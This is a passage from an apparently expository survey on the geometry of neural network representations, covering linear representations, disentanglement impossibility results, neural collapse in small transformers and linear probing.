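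Suppose the output vectors for two English words and their French equivalents have one coordinate for gender and one for language. A hidden state (*a*, *b*) gives the words in the table below scores of 0, *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. If we replace the hidden state with (*a*, *b* − *a*), the output vectors in the last column give the same scores.

| Word | Output vector | Equivalent output vector |
|---|---|---|
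| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

In both versions, the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "roi" to "reine". But the gender step and the language step are perpendicular in the first version and have a cosine of 0.71 in the second. In the first version, "roi" is closer to "king" than to "queen". In the second, it is closer to "queen", even though "roi" and "queen" differ in both gender and language. A model's loss is the same for both versions.

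Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, therefore ask researchers to state which changes of coordinates their claims about representations allow. An invertible linear map followed by a shift keeps parallel lines parallel but can change angles and lengths, so a claim about cosines needs an additional assumption. Probes and steering vectors also change in different ways. In the example, the steering vector that makes a word female stays at (1, 0), while the probe weights that read gender from a word's vector change from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

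This problem is more serious in some parts of the network than in others. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by taking their dot products. Yao and colleagues point out that one can transform the queries and undo the transformation in the keys without changing the model's outputs, so the angles among queries depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The transformation doesn't change the main hidden states, so it isn't an argument against measuring angles between them.

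Park and colleagues propose to settle the choice of angles with a *causal inner product*, a replacement for the ordinary dot product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same, as gender and language can. The new product has to make the directions of all such pairs perpendicular. Finding it directly would require a large number of known concept directions, so they assume that the value of one concept in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is uncorrelated with the value of the other. One product that then meets the requirement is

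⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(*g*)⁻¹ *v*,

where Cov(*g*) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. In the four-word example, this makes gender and language perpendicular again in the second version and restores the original neighbours.

They also prove that this product maps each concept's direction among output vectors to its direction among hidden states. Under the theory's assumptions, word pairs are therefore enough to build both a probe and a steering vector. Adding the steering vector changes the odds of the target concept but not those of any causally separable concept.

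However, the requirement doesn't determine a unique inner product. In a hidden state with *d* units, it leaves *d* numbers free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that the definition also needs pairs of single words, which don't exist for concepts such as sycophancy. The tests with nonsense categories showed that right angles under this inner product are weak evidence.

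Gradient descent may partly determine the angles between representations, which the loss leaves open. The results of Saxe and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues both depend on the starting weights, and in both cases ordinary angles carry some meaning. That would explain why plain cosines are often useful even though nothing in the loss requires them to be.

### How parallel differences develop during training

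Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, track how the alignment of concept directions changes during training. Their setting has two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They subtract the average hidden state for red circles from the average for red squares, then do the same for blue circles and squares. The cosine between the two differences is the *abstraction* score *α*, which is 1 when the shape direction is the same for both colours.

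The exact solution is for a two-layer linear network trained on squared error, and it rests on two main assumptions. The output weights are always at their best value for the current hidden states. The similarities between examples also have a symmetry that lets one split the hidden state into perpendicular parts. One part depends on shape alone, and another depends on the particular combination of shape and colour. If their squared sizes are *S* and *X*, then

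*α* = (*S* − *X*) / (*S* + *X*).

Each part's strength in the inputs and in the target outputs determines how fast it grows. Late in training, *S* is proportional to √(*S*ᵢₙ × *S*ₒᵤₜ), and *X* is proportional to √(*X*ᵢₙ × *X*ₒᵤₜ) with the same constant. The final ratio of *X* to *S* is therefore the geometric mean of their ratios in the inputs and in the target outputs.

The choice of targets can therefore determine the outcome. If the network has to output shape and colour separately, *X*ₒᵤₜ is 0 and *α* tends to 1. If it instead has to give each of the four coloured shapes its own label, and the inputs are equally unstructured, *X* equals *S* for both inputs and targets. Then *α* tends to 0, and the shape direction for red objects ends up perpendicular to the one for blue objects.

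A linear probe trained on both colours can still separate squares from circles perfectly when *α* is 0, as it could with Olah's local code. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives similar counterexamples, in which linear classifiers make no errors on either concept but the representation is far from a sum of one part per concept. One example scores only 0.32 on a scale where 1 means an exact sum.

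Probes transfer less well to new combinations when *α* is lower. Yang and colleagues derive a formula for the error of a shape probe trained only on red objects and tested on blue ones. If the distance between the blue shapes is four times the noise along the probe's direction, the error is about 2% for *α* = 1, 16% for *α* = 0.5 and 50% for *α* = 0, which is no better than guessing.

Real networks rarely reach the perfect alignment that simpler theories predict. Yang and colleagues trained a deep image network on pictures of 3D shapes, and its *α* rose and fell during training before levelling off well below 1. In their theory, more layers increase the alignment, and the scale of the starting weights caps it. With ReLU, the hidden states depend more on the structure of the inputs and less on the targets. They prove that ReLU and a smoother alternative both make the directions less parallel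 than they were just before the non-linear step, and they found the same pattern in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

### The last layer and the middle layers

The theorems of Jiang et al. and Park et al. apply only to the last layer. They use a softmax formula in which the hidden state is multiplied directly by the output vectors, and in a transformer only the final hidden state is multiplied this way. Lee et al. object to papers that cite these theorems to justify linear methods in earlier layers.

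The experiments Lee and colleagues review make this problem worse, because they mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Probes and steering for sentiment work best there and get worse towards the last layer. In one study of six concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, both methods worked best at layer 15 of 28. Reported non-linear codes, however, came most often from the last layer. They consider the mismatch an open problem.

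The theories of Saxe and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues do cover inner layers, but in much simpler networks with no attention. Their emphasis on data fits a finding about language models by Merullo and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review. A linear map from subject to object tends to exist for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for those with rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't explain why the middle layers do best.

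In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) look for an explanation in the architecture. At every layer, attention copies information out of hidden states with a linear map. If such a map reads a concept from a hidden state *h* as *w*·*h*, only the part of *h* along *w* affects the result, and *w* is the same in every context. A concept that later layers read this way must therefore occupy a fixed direction, or a fixed subspace if the map outputs several numbers.

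This follows directly from assuming that the network reads the concept linearly, but that assumption is most of what needed explaining. Transformers also contain non-linear blocks, which can use concepts that no single weighted sum would recover. The argument therefore covers only concepts that are read linearly, and it does not establish how many of those there are.

In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small non-linear network in place of its linear output step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%, so the task doesn't force a linear code. In some runs, the model did arrange the numbers in a regular circular pattern, and there the probe succeeded. Saurez and colleagues contrast this result with the explanation based on gradient descent, but it doesn't refute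 that explanation, because Jiang and colleagues also assume a linear output step.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

All of these theories assume that the network is trained on targets that depend on the concepts. Disentanglement researchers long hoped to recover the separate factors behind a set of images from the images alone. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the data and the learning method.

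Imagine pictures of a disc whose size *z*₁ and brightness *z*₂ vary independently, each following the same bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around an average of 0. Now define two other factors by rotating the axes 45 degrees:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

The first makes the disc larger and brighter, and the second makes it larger and dimmer. The probability of a pair (*z*₁, *z*₂) depends only on *z*₁² + *z*₂², which equals *u*₁² + *u*₂². So the new factors are also independent and follow the same bell curve.

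A program that picks *u*₁ and *u*₂ at random, converts them to size and brightness and then draws the disc produces exactly the same collection of pictures, so no number of pictures could show whether *u*₁ and *u*₂ or size and brightness are the "true" factors. Changing only the size changes both *u*₁ and *u*₂, so a code with one unit for size and one for brightness mixes *u*₁ and *u*₂, and vice versa.

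The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors, whether or not they are Gaussian. One can stretch each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the axes and then reverse the stretching. This gives new factors with the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones.

In the Gaussian case, this problem affects only the choice of axes, so distances stay the same. Someone with labels for size could still find its direction with a linear probe. The theorem rules out identifying the human concepts without labels or assumptions, but a network may still encode them.

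Real data might have enough structure to make the theorem irrelevant, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment, training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, most of them artificial, whose true factors were known. All were versions of the *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The team compared six methods meant to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths with 50 random starts at each strength, and scored the results with six measures.

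*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that luck and settings affected scores more than the choice of method, which explained only 37% of the variation. Settings that had worked well on one dataset beat randomly chosen ones on another only 59.3% of the time. A lucky run with bad settings could easily beat an unlucky run with the best ones, and the study found no measurement that could reliably tell them apart without labels. It also found no sign that more disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

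### Assumptions that restore an answer

Training with labels is one way to avoid the theorem's limits. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a result on networks trained to classify. The result assumes that some set of factors generates the data, that the network's representation keeps all the information about them, and that all of them matter for the task. Under these and some more technical conditions, the representation at the best possible solution is a linear function of the factors.

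A linear function can still mix the factors, as the 45-degree rotation does. Klindt and colleagues therefore also assume that the factors are *sparse*, meaning that most are zero for any one input. If size and brightness were both usually zero and rarely nonzero at the same time, the data would lie mostly along two lines, one for each factor, and the rotated axes would fit those lines badly. Sparse autoencoders also depend on this assumption.

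The two steps don't fit together perfectly. The first requires that one can recover the factors from the representation, but Klindt and colleagues want to apply it to networks with far fewer units than factors. With superposition, recovery is possible only if the inputs are sparse enough. Their test of additivity is suggestive but small. In an image model, the hidden state for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of the states for pictures of each alone, and they found the same tendency across ten such examples.

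Another solution is to restrict how factors affect the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) requires *orthogonal influence*, which means that for every image, the pixel change caused by slightly varying one factor must be perpendicular to the pixel change caused by slightly varying any other. For example, moving a disc to the right brightens pixels on one side and darkens them on the other, while enlarging it brightens both sides, so the contributions from the two sides cancel in the dot product.

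Simon and colleagues prove that, under this condition and some further restrictions on the function that produces the images, one can recover independent factors without labels, up to their order and scale. At most one factor may be Gaussian, which excludes the disc with two Gaussian factors. They extend the result to statistically dependent factors, provided that every combination of values is possible. This requirement also rules out some descriptions that have orthogonal influence. For example, two coordinates along the sides of a rectangular field can give the position of a ball, and so can a distance and an angle from the centre. Both descriptions have orthogonal influence, but the second fails the requirement because some combinations of distance and angle would put the ball off the field.

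This is compatible with the theorem, which only rules out unsupervised disentanglement without assumptions, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Some of the concepts people care about clearly don't have orthogonal influence. For example, making a rectangle taller and making it larger overall both brighten pixels along its top edge, so the two changes overlap. Simon and colleagues would reply that orthogonal influence is part of what makes something a separate concept, but then the method may recover factors other than the ones people would name.

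### Nearly equal outputs, different hidden states

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about models that use softmax. If two such models assign the same probabilities to every output for every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer hidden states into the other's. The theorem requires that the hidden states and output vectors spread over all the available dimensions.

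Linear maps keep parallel differences parallel. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem from 2024 that fits this fact. Under the theorem's conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

But separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations. A small version of their construction uses two units and four labels. Each label's output vector has length 10, and each input's hidden state has length 1 and points towards the correct label's vector.

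| Label | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | right | right |
| dog | up | left |
| car | left | up |
| truck | down | down |

Both models give the correct label a probability of 99.99% and differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01% among the wrong labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is about 0.0005, and it shrinks towards zero as the output vectors get longer.

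The hidden states remain different however long those vectors get. The cosine between cats and dogs is 0 in model A and −1 in model B, while the cosine between cats and cars is −1 in model A and 0 in model B. No linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and the opposite pair is cats and cars in model A but cats and dogs in model B. So two classifiers can be almost perfect and give almost the same outputs, even though cats are closer to dogs in one and closer to cars in the other.

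Nielsen and colleagues also found this in practice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and some of the classifiers performed similarly but had substantially different hidden states, apparently for much the same reason.

They then define a stricter distance between models. A small value of this distance does guarantee similar hidden states. It compares how the logarithms of the probabilities vary across inputs and labels. In the example, one model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.005%, and the other gives it about 0.0000002%. This difference hardly affects the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the logarithms are far apart.

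The construction is easiest when each input has a single correct label, as in image classification. Language models usually spread probability over several plausible next words, and matching those probabilities constrains the hidden states more tightly. But very unlikely words contribute little to the training loss, so good predictions alone don't guarantee that two language models represent the same contexts as similar.

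## Experiments on small networks with known structure

Nielsen and colleagues constructed two models with nearly equal outputs but different hidden states. Experiments on small networks can show how often ordinary training produces such differences, and which concepts determine the distances between hidden states. Researchers choose the task in these experiments, so they know which concepts the network needs and can check its hidden states against them.

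### Two networks that draw the same picture

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network draws only that picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers can plot each hidden unit's value at every pixel as an image, which shows what the unit does for every possible input. This is not feasible for a language model.

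One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced the next generation by randomly changing the networks that generated them. The networks started small and grew, because these changes could add new units as well as adjust connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from. Kumar and colleagues studied the networks that generated pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

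They made the other network by rearranging the evolved one into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. (Gradient descent failed in all three attempts on the evolved network's original wiring.) The layered network could have represented the picture as the evolved one did, but it learned a different way to draw practically the same picture.

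In the evolved skull network, the units' pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and stay symmetrical. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final output, after 12 layers.

The way a network computes a drawing can affect which of its hidden states are similar. Suppose a network has to draw two eyes, equally far to the left and right of the midline. It could compute each pixel's distance from the midline and use a single "eye" unit for both sides, or it could add the outputs of a "left eye" unit and a "right eye" unit. Both methods produce the same picture. With the single unit, a pixel in the left eye has the same hidden state as its mirror image in the right eye. With two units, the hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1),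 which have a cosine similarity of 0. A linear probe for "eye" would work perfectly on both networks.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, as the two-unit network does, and *entangled* if things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored* representation. It is unified because it handles each concept once, and factored because it keeps separate concepts apart, which is close to what other researchers call disentangled. Yang and colleagues' networks with an *α* of 0 are fractured by this definition, because they have one shape direction for red objects and another for blue ones.

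### What changing one weight does

Kumar and colleagues also swept one weight at a time through a range of values and redrew the picture. In the evolved networks, many of these sweeps changed something a person would recognise. One weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, another made it wink, and a third swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained networks, the sweeps mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. For example, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The published figures show sweeps selected to present both kinds of network at their best, but the team also released all the others.

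These sweeps measure how the whole picture changes when the network changes, which is relevant to how easily further training could adapt the network. They don't test disentanglement in the usual sense, which concerns whether someone can read or edit a concept in a hidden state. The inputs are pixel positions, and the width of the mouth is the same for all of them, so no hidden state could encode that width as a property of the input.

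If some rotation of a layer made all its units symmetrical, they must have been symmetrical before the rotation, because the original units are weighted sums of the rotated ones and any weighted sum of symmetrical pictures is symmetrical. For symmetry, this answers the objection that the trained network is just as orderly, but along directions that don't line up with single units.

The objection is stronger for parts such as the eyes and mouth, which a rotation could mix together. Kumar and colleagues rotated each layer to its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its hidden states vary most. The trained skull network's units then looked slightly more organised, but still far less organised than the evolved network's. They also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour the original units, and again got meaningful changes from the evolved network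 and distortions from the trained one. These results make a hidden orderly code in the trained network unlikely, though Kumar and colleagues didn't try every possible rotation.

### How far the comparison reaches

The biggest limitation is that each network learned a single picture. The training data contains no skull with its mouth open, so gradient descent gets no signal to separate the mouth from the rest. The theories that predict separate directions all rely on concepts that vary across the data. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two skulls, or eight, or trillions, and leave this to future work.

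The networks' units also use an unusual mixture of functions, including sines and bell curves. A bell curve of the horizontal position has the same value on both sides of the midline, so one such unit can make a picture symmetrical. To check whether the mixture caused the disorder, the team trained networks that used only ReLU. The units in these networks showed skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out in the final image. This suggests that the disorder doesn't depend on the unusual functions, but the team had no evolved ReLU network for comparison.

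Human choices shaped the evolved networks as well. People like symmetrical pictures, and they probably kept the ones whose offspring looked interesting. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same evolutionary algorithm but gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. So the open-ended search may matter more than the difference between evolution and gradient descent, but it is hard to know what the equivalent would be for a language model.

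Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, in all three attempts at each sum. They take this as a sign that the model has separate addition procedures for different objects, but such errors could have other causes, and GPT-4 did not make this one. They also suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues gives a different explanation, that superposition is a good solution when concepts are rarely active together.

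### Training for regular hidden states

If gradient descent tends to produce irregular representations, one can try adding a term to the training loss that discourages them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, did this with an autoencoder that compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers and reconstructs it. The main network is trained on

task error + *λ* × reconstruction error,

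where *λ* sets how much regularity counts. The idea is that regular activity is easier to compress. The method first rescales the activity to a fixed variance, so the main network can't lower the reconstruction error just by making its activity weaker. The autoencoder itself learns only from the cases it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular activity, and the pressure on the main network would disappear.

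On the butterfly, this produced more symmetrical units than ordinary gradient descent did. But the improvement depended on the random starting weights, and the regularised networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Sheppard and colleagues judged the representations by eye, so they also ran an experiment whose results they could measure numerically.

They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, the task Saurez and colleagues also used. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97. There are 9,312 such problems, and the network trained on half of them. Networks often learn the training problems quickly but solve new ones only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. In one run, the network fitted the training half in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise.

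The table shows the median number of steps, over eight runs, before the network got at least 99% of the unseen problems right. Without the autoencoder, the median was 98,000. All these runs used weight decay, a standard technique that continually shrinks the weights a little.

| What the autoencoder compressed | Learned from best cases | Learned from all cases | Random, never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
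| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The best result, a 12-fold reduction from 98,000 steps to 8,000, came from regularising attention weights, which control how much information moves between positions. Regularising the hidden units gave only a two- to threefold reduction. Even an untrained autoencoder that compressed a whole layer's units cut the steps to 41,000, so much of the benefit in that case may come from forcing the activity into few dimensions. Without weight decay, the speed-up reached 114-fold, but two of the eight runs did not generalise within the four-million-step limit. The method also requires more computation per step.

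The experiment supports the idea that more regular activity helps a network generalise. Whether it produced disentangled representations is less clear, because the added term rewards compressibility and Sheppard and colleagues didn't measure whether concepts were separate. Kumar and colleagues had themselves warned that compressibility and disentanglement differ, since the shortest description of a skull need not include a separate control for its jaw.

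### Easy concepts take up more of the variance

In Picbreeder networks, it is unclear what counts as a concept. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance which concepts a network had to compute. In their simplest experiment, a four-layer network receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes an easy concept, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the number of 1s among four other inputs is odd. The remaining 27 inputs are irrelevant, and the two concepts are statistically independent.

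The network learned to compute both concepts perfectly on new examples. It computes both answers from its last hidden layer with the same kind of linear step, so a linear probe could find a direction for each concept there. But the two concepts account for very different shares of that layer's variance.

Lampinen and colleagues measured the share of variance each concept explains with a linear regression that predicts every unit's value from the concept's value, the reverse of what a probe does. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy concept explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

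To calculate how these shares affect distances, suppose they are exactly 50% and 5%, both values of each concept are equally common, and the remaining 45% of the variance is unrelated to either concept. If we scale the total variance to 1, a difference in a concept with share *s* adds 4*s* to the average squared distance, and the unrelated variation adds 2 × 0.45 = 0.9.

| The two inputs differ in | Average squared distance |
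|---|---|
| neither concept | 0.9 |
| the hard concept | 1.1 |
| the easy concept | 2.9 |
| both concepts | 3.1 |

Nearby states therefore tend to share the easy concept, but their closeness is only weak evidence that they share the hard one. The language-and-truth example had the same imbalance, but here ordinary training produced it.

The first two principal components, which researchers often use to plot hidden states, show two clean clusters for the easy concept and no visible trace of the hard one. Looking at single units doesn't help much either, because even units that carry information about the hard concept usually vary more with the easy one.

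### Why the hard concept takes up so little

The order of learning is part of the explanation. The network learns the easy concept almost immediately, and concepts learned earlier tend to take up more variance. The easy concept's share then grows further while the network learns the hard one. To separate order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard concept first. This narrowed the gap, but the easy concept still took up more variance.

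A network can also compute a hard concept in several ways. For example, a smaller version has two inputs, *X* and *Y*, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The table gives two codes that each use two units.

| *X*, *Y* | Answer | Code A: "*X* or *Y*", "*X* and *Y*" | Code B: "only *X*", "only *Y*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
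| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

A linear readout can compute the right answer from either code, by subtracting one unit from the other in code A or adding the two units in code B. But code A gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden state and keeps (0, 0) and (1, 1) apart, while code B does the reverse. No transformation can turn one code into the other, because each loses a distinction that the other keeps. In both codes, the answer explains only a third of the variance, and the rest comes from differences between inputs with the same answer. A unit that just copies an input has no such extra variance.

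Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured how much variance all the patterns of the relevant inputs explained together, which includes the intermediate steps in computing the hard concept. With simultaneous training, a large gap remained. When the network learned the hard concept first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases slightly reversed. So learning order and the variety of possible codes together seem to explain most of the bias. The 5% share understates how much of the layer helps compute the hard concept, but it is still a fair measure of how little the concept's value affects distances.

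Concepts also take up more variance if they are more common in the training data or, in transformers, if the model has to output them earlier. Lampinen and colleagues found similar patterns in image networks and transformers, and with various training methods, but some combinations of architecture, training method and task weakened or reversed the bias.

### When similarity scores mislead

The imbalance also affects comparisons between networks. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each of several combinations of tasks and compared them using representational similarity analysis. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard concept looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard concept didn't look particularly similar to each other. We would expect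 this if some had found a solution like code A and others had found one like code B.

In another comparison, networks trained on several hard concepts were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy concepts from the same inputs. A researcher who matched networks by similarity would have paired the networks trained on hard concepts with networks that couldn't do their task.

Neuroscientists could face the same problem when they compare models with brains. They often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, and treat that as the upper limit on how well any model could predict it. If two people compute something important in incompatible ways, a model could reach this limit without computing it. Lampinen and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, since it isn't known whether brains have the same biases.

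They add a thought experiment with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version, in the style of a scheme by van Dijk and colleagues, uses a secret odd number, say 101. Encryption adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to a 0 or a 1. Decryption takes the remainder after dividing by 101, then checks whether it is odd (1) or even (0).

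| Secret value | Calculation | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 | 714 |
| 0 | 0 + 4 + 7 × 101 | 711 |
| 1 | 1 + 2 + 52 × 101 | 5,255 |

The encrypted values 714 and 5,255 both stand for 1, although 714 is much closer to 711, which stands for 0. Calculations on the encrypted values still work, as long as the small random numbers stay small enough. For example, multiplying 714 by 711 gives a number with remainder 28, which is even and so decrypts to 0, the correct answer for 1 × 0. A system could use such numbers for complicated calculations, and similarities between them would reveal almost nothing about what it was calculating.

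This proves that a system can compute with information that distances between its states don't reflect. It isn't evidence that trained networks work this way, and it is a much more extreme case than the experiments. Decryption takes a non-linear step and a secret number, so a linear probe would fail too, whereas a simple linear readout finds the hard concept in the trained networks.

### From shared meaning to shared label

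Distances between hidden states also change during training. When each input has exactly one correct label and all labels are equally common, the theory of *neural collapse* predicts that inputs with the same label end up with identical hidden states in the last layer. It predicts that the states for any two different labels end up equally far apart, so the states for cars would be as far from those for trucks as from those for dogs.

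Training a language model tends to make the hidden states of two contexts similar if the same words often follow both. But most long contexts occur only once in the training text, with one next word each, so few of them share next words in this way. The theory therefore seems to imply that the hidden states for these contexts should not reflect similarity in meaning, yet language models clearly learn it.

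*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied the conflict in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input has three words: a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The model must predict one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE for "768 dark-red small-circle". The labels are unrelated symbols to the model, so RED_CIRCLE has no more in common with RED_SQUARE than with BLUE_STAR.

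Zhao and colleagues compared the last layer's hidden states for all 800 inputs with two tables. One table lists how many attributes each pair of inputs shares (0, 1 or 2), and the other lists whether the pair has the same label. Early in training, the hidden states matched the shared-attribute table, in some models with a correlation close to 1. This match later weakened, while the match with the label table kept growing. Both phases were clearest in the largest models, so limited capacity didn't cause the early match with shared attributes.

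Two inputs with the same label also share both attributes, so the two tables are correlated, at 0.71 for this language. Even a completely collapsed model would therefore score 0.71 on shared attributes. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Similarity between inputs that shared an attribute again rose early and then weakened, so same-label pairs do not explain the shift.

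Two more complicated languages gave the same general pattern. In one, the categories of a sentence's subject and verb together determine its object, and some categories are much more common than others. In the other, the next word's category depends on the sentence's tree structure, which brackets mark in the text. The shift was less complete in this second language, especially in models with only 8 or 16 units per layer. Eight units are too few to place all 16 labels equally far apart, but that can't be the whole explanation, since 16 units are enough.

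### Why the similarity appears and then fades

A much simpler model, which Zhao and colleagues could analyse mathematically, behaves in the same way. Its hidden state is the sum of one vector for each word in the input, rescaled to length 1. Training pulls each hidden state towards the output vector of the correct label, and can do this only by changing the word vectors. When training on a red circle changes the vector for "red", the hidden states of all other red inputs move as well.

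Zhao and colleagues prove that if the outputs start out balanced and the output vectors are held fixed and equally far apart, the first training step moves the hidden state for label *k* approximately in the direction

*w*ₖ + *m* × (the sum over all labels *j* of *s*ₖⱼ*w*ⱼ),

where *w* is a label's output vector, *m* is the number of inputs per label and *s*ₖⱼ is the number of attributes that labels *k* and *j* share. With 100 inputs per label, the shared part is far larger than the individual part. The formula then gives the following cosines with the movement for "red circle", next to the cosines between hidden states that the theory predicts for the end of training.

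| Label | After the first step | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| red square | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| blue circle | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| blue square | −0.71 | −0.14 |

(Colour counts for more than shape here because there are only two colours, so a shared colour links more of the labels.)

The similarity fades because every input also contains a unique number with its own vector, which training can adjust to move that input's hidden state without affecting any other. Given enough time, training can therefore put each hidden state where the loss is lowest, whatever words the input shares with others. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best solution has the collapsed arrangement, but they assume that training reaches it.

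The directions also change. In the early phase of this model, the step from circle to square is almost identical for red and blue objects, so Yang and colleagues' *α* is close to 1. After the collapse, the two steps are perpendicular and *α* is 0, so a shape probe trained only on red objects would fail on blue ones.

The collapse requires rescaling the hidden state to length 1. Without rescaling, the simple model keeps some of the similarity between related inputs at the end of training. This fits the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which linear networks have no rescaling and their final representations still depend on the structure of the inputs.

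### Differences between layers

Neural collapse is a theory about the last layer, so Zhao and colleagues also examined the other layers of their transformers. The label arrangement was generally strongest near the output. In the language of colours and shapes, earlier and middle layers could keep the similarity between related inputs even when the last layer lost it. In the two more complicated languages, the upper layers often showed both patterns strongly, so the layers did not divide neatly into early ones that encode meaning and late ones that encode labels.

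It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. The small transformers were trained on the same data up to 10,000 times and predicted only one word per example. Large language models see most of their text only about once, so they may never get far into the later phase. They also learn from many short contexts, which recur with different next words and could keep related contexts together. Zhao and colleagues say that settling this requires experiments using only fresh data.

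## Reading concepts out of trained models

Unlike with the small networks, researchers studying a model trained on ordinary text or photographs have to guess which concepts its hidden states encode and then test the guess.

### Word analogies

The first popular test used word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to words. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", one computes king − man + woman and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. If that word is "queen", the step from "man" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "queen".

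Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one such test but under 30% on a larger one.

The analogy test also measures nearness along with direction. If "king" and "man" are close together, king − man is short, so adding it to "woman" gives a point near "woman", where "queen" may be the nearest word anyway. A correct answer is then weak evidence that the step from "man" to "king" is parallel to the step from "woman" to "queen". The test can also fail when the step is nearly correct, because "princess" may be slightly closer to the result than "queen".

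### Training a linear probe

Transformers compute a different hidden state for a word in each context, so researchers now usually train a classifier on the hidden states. Training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, takes four steps.

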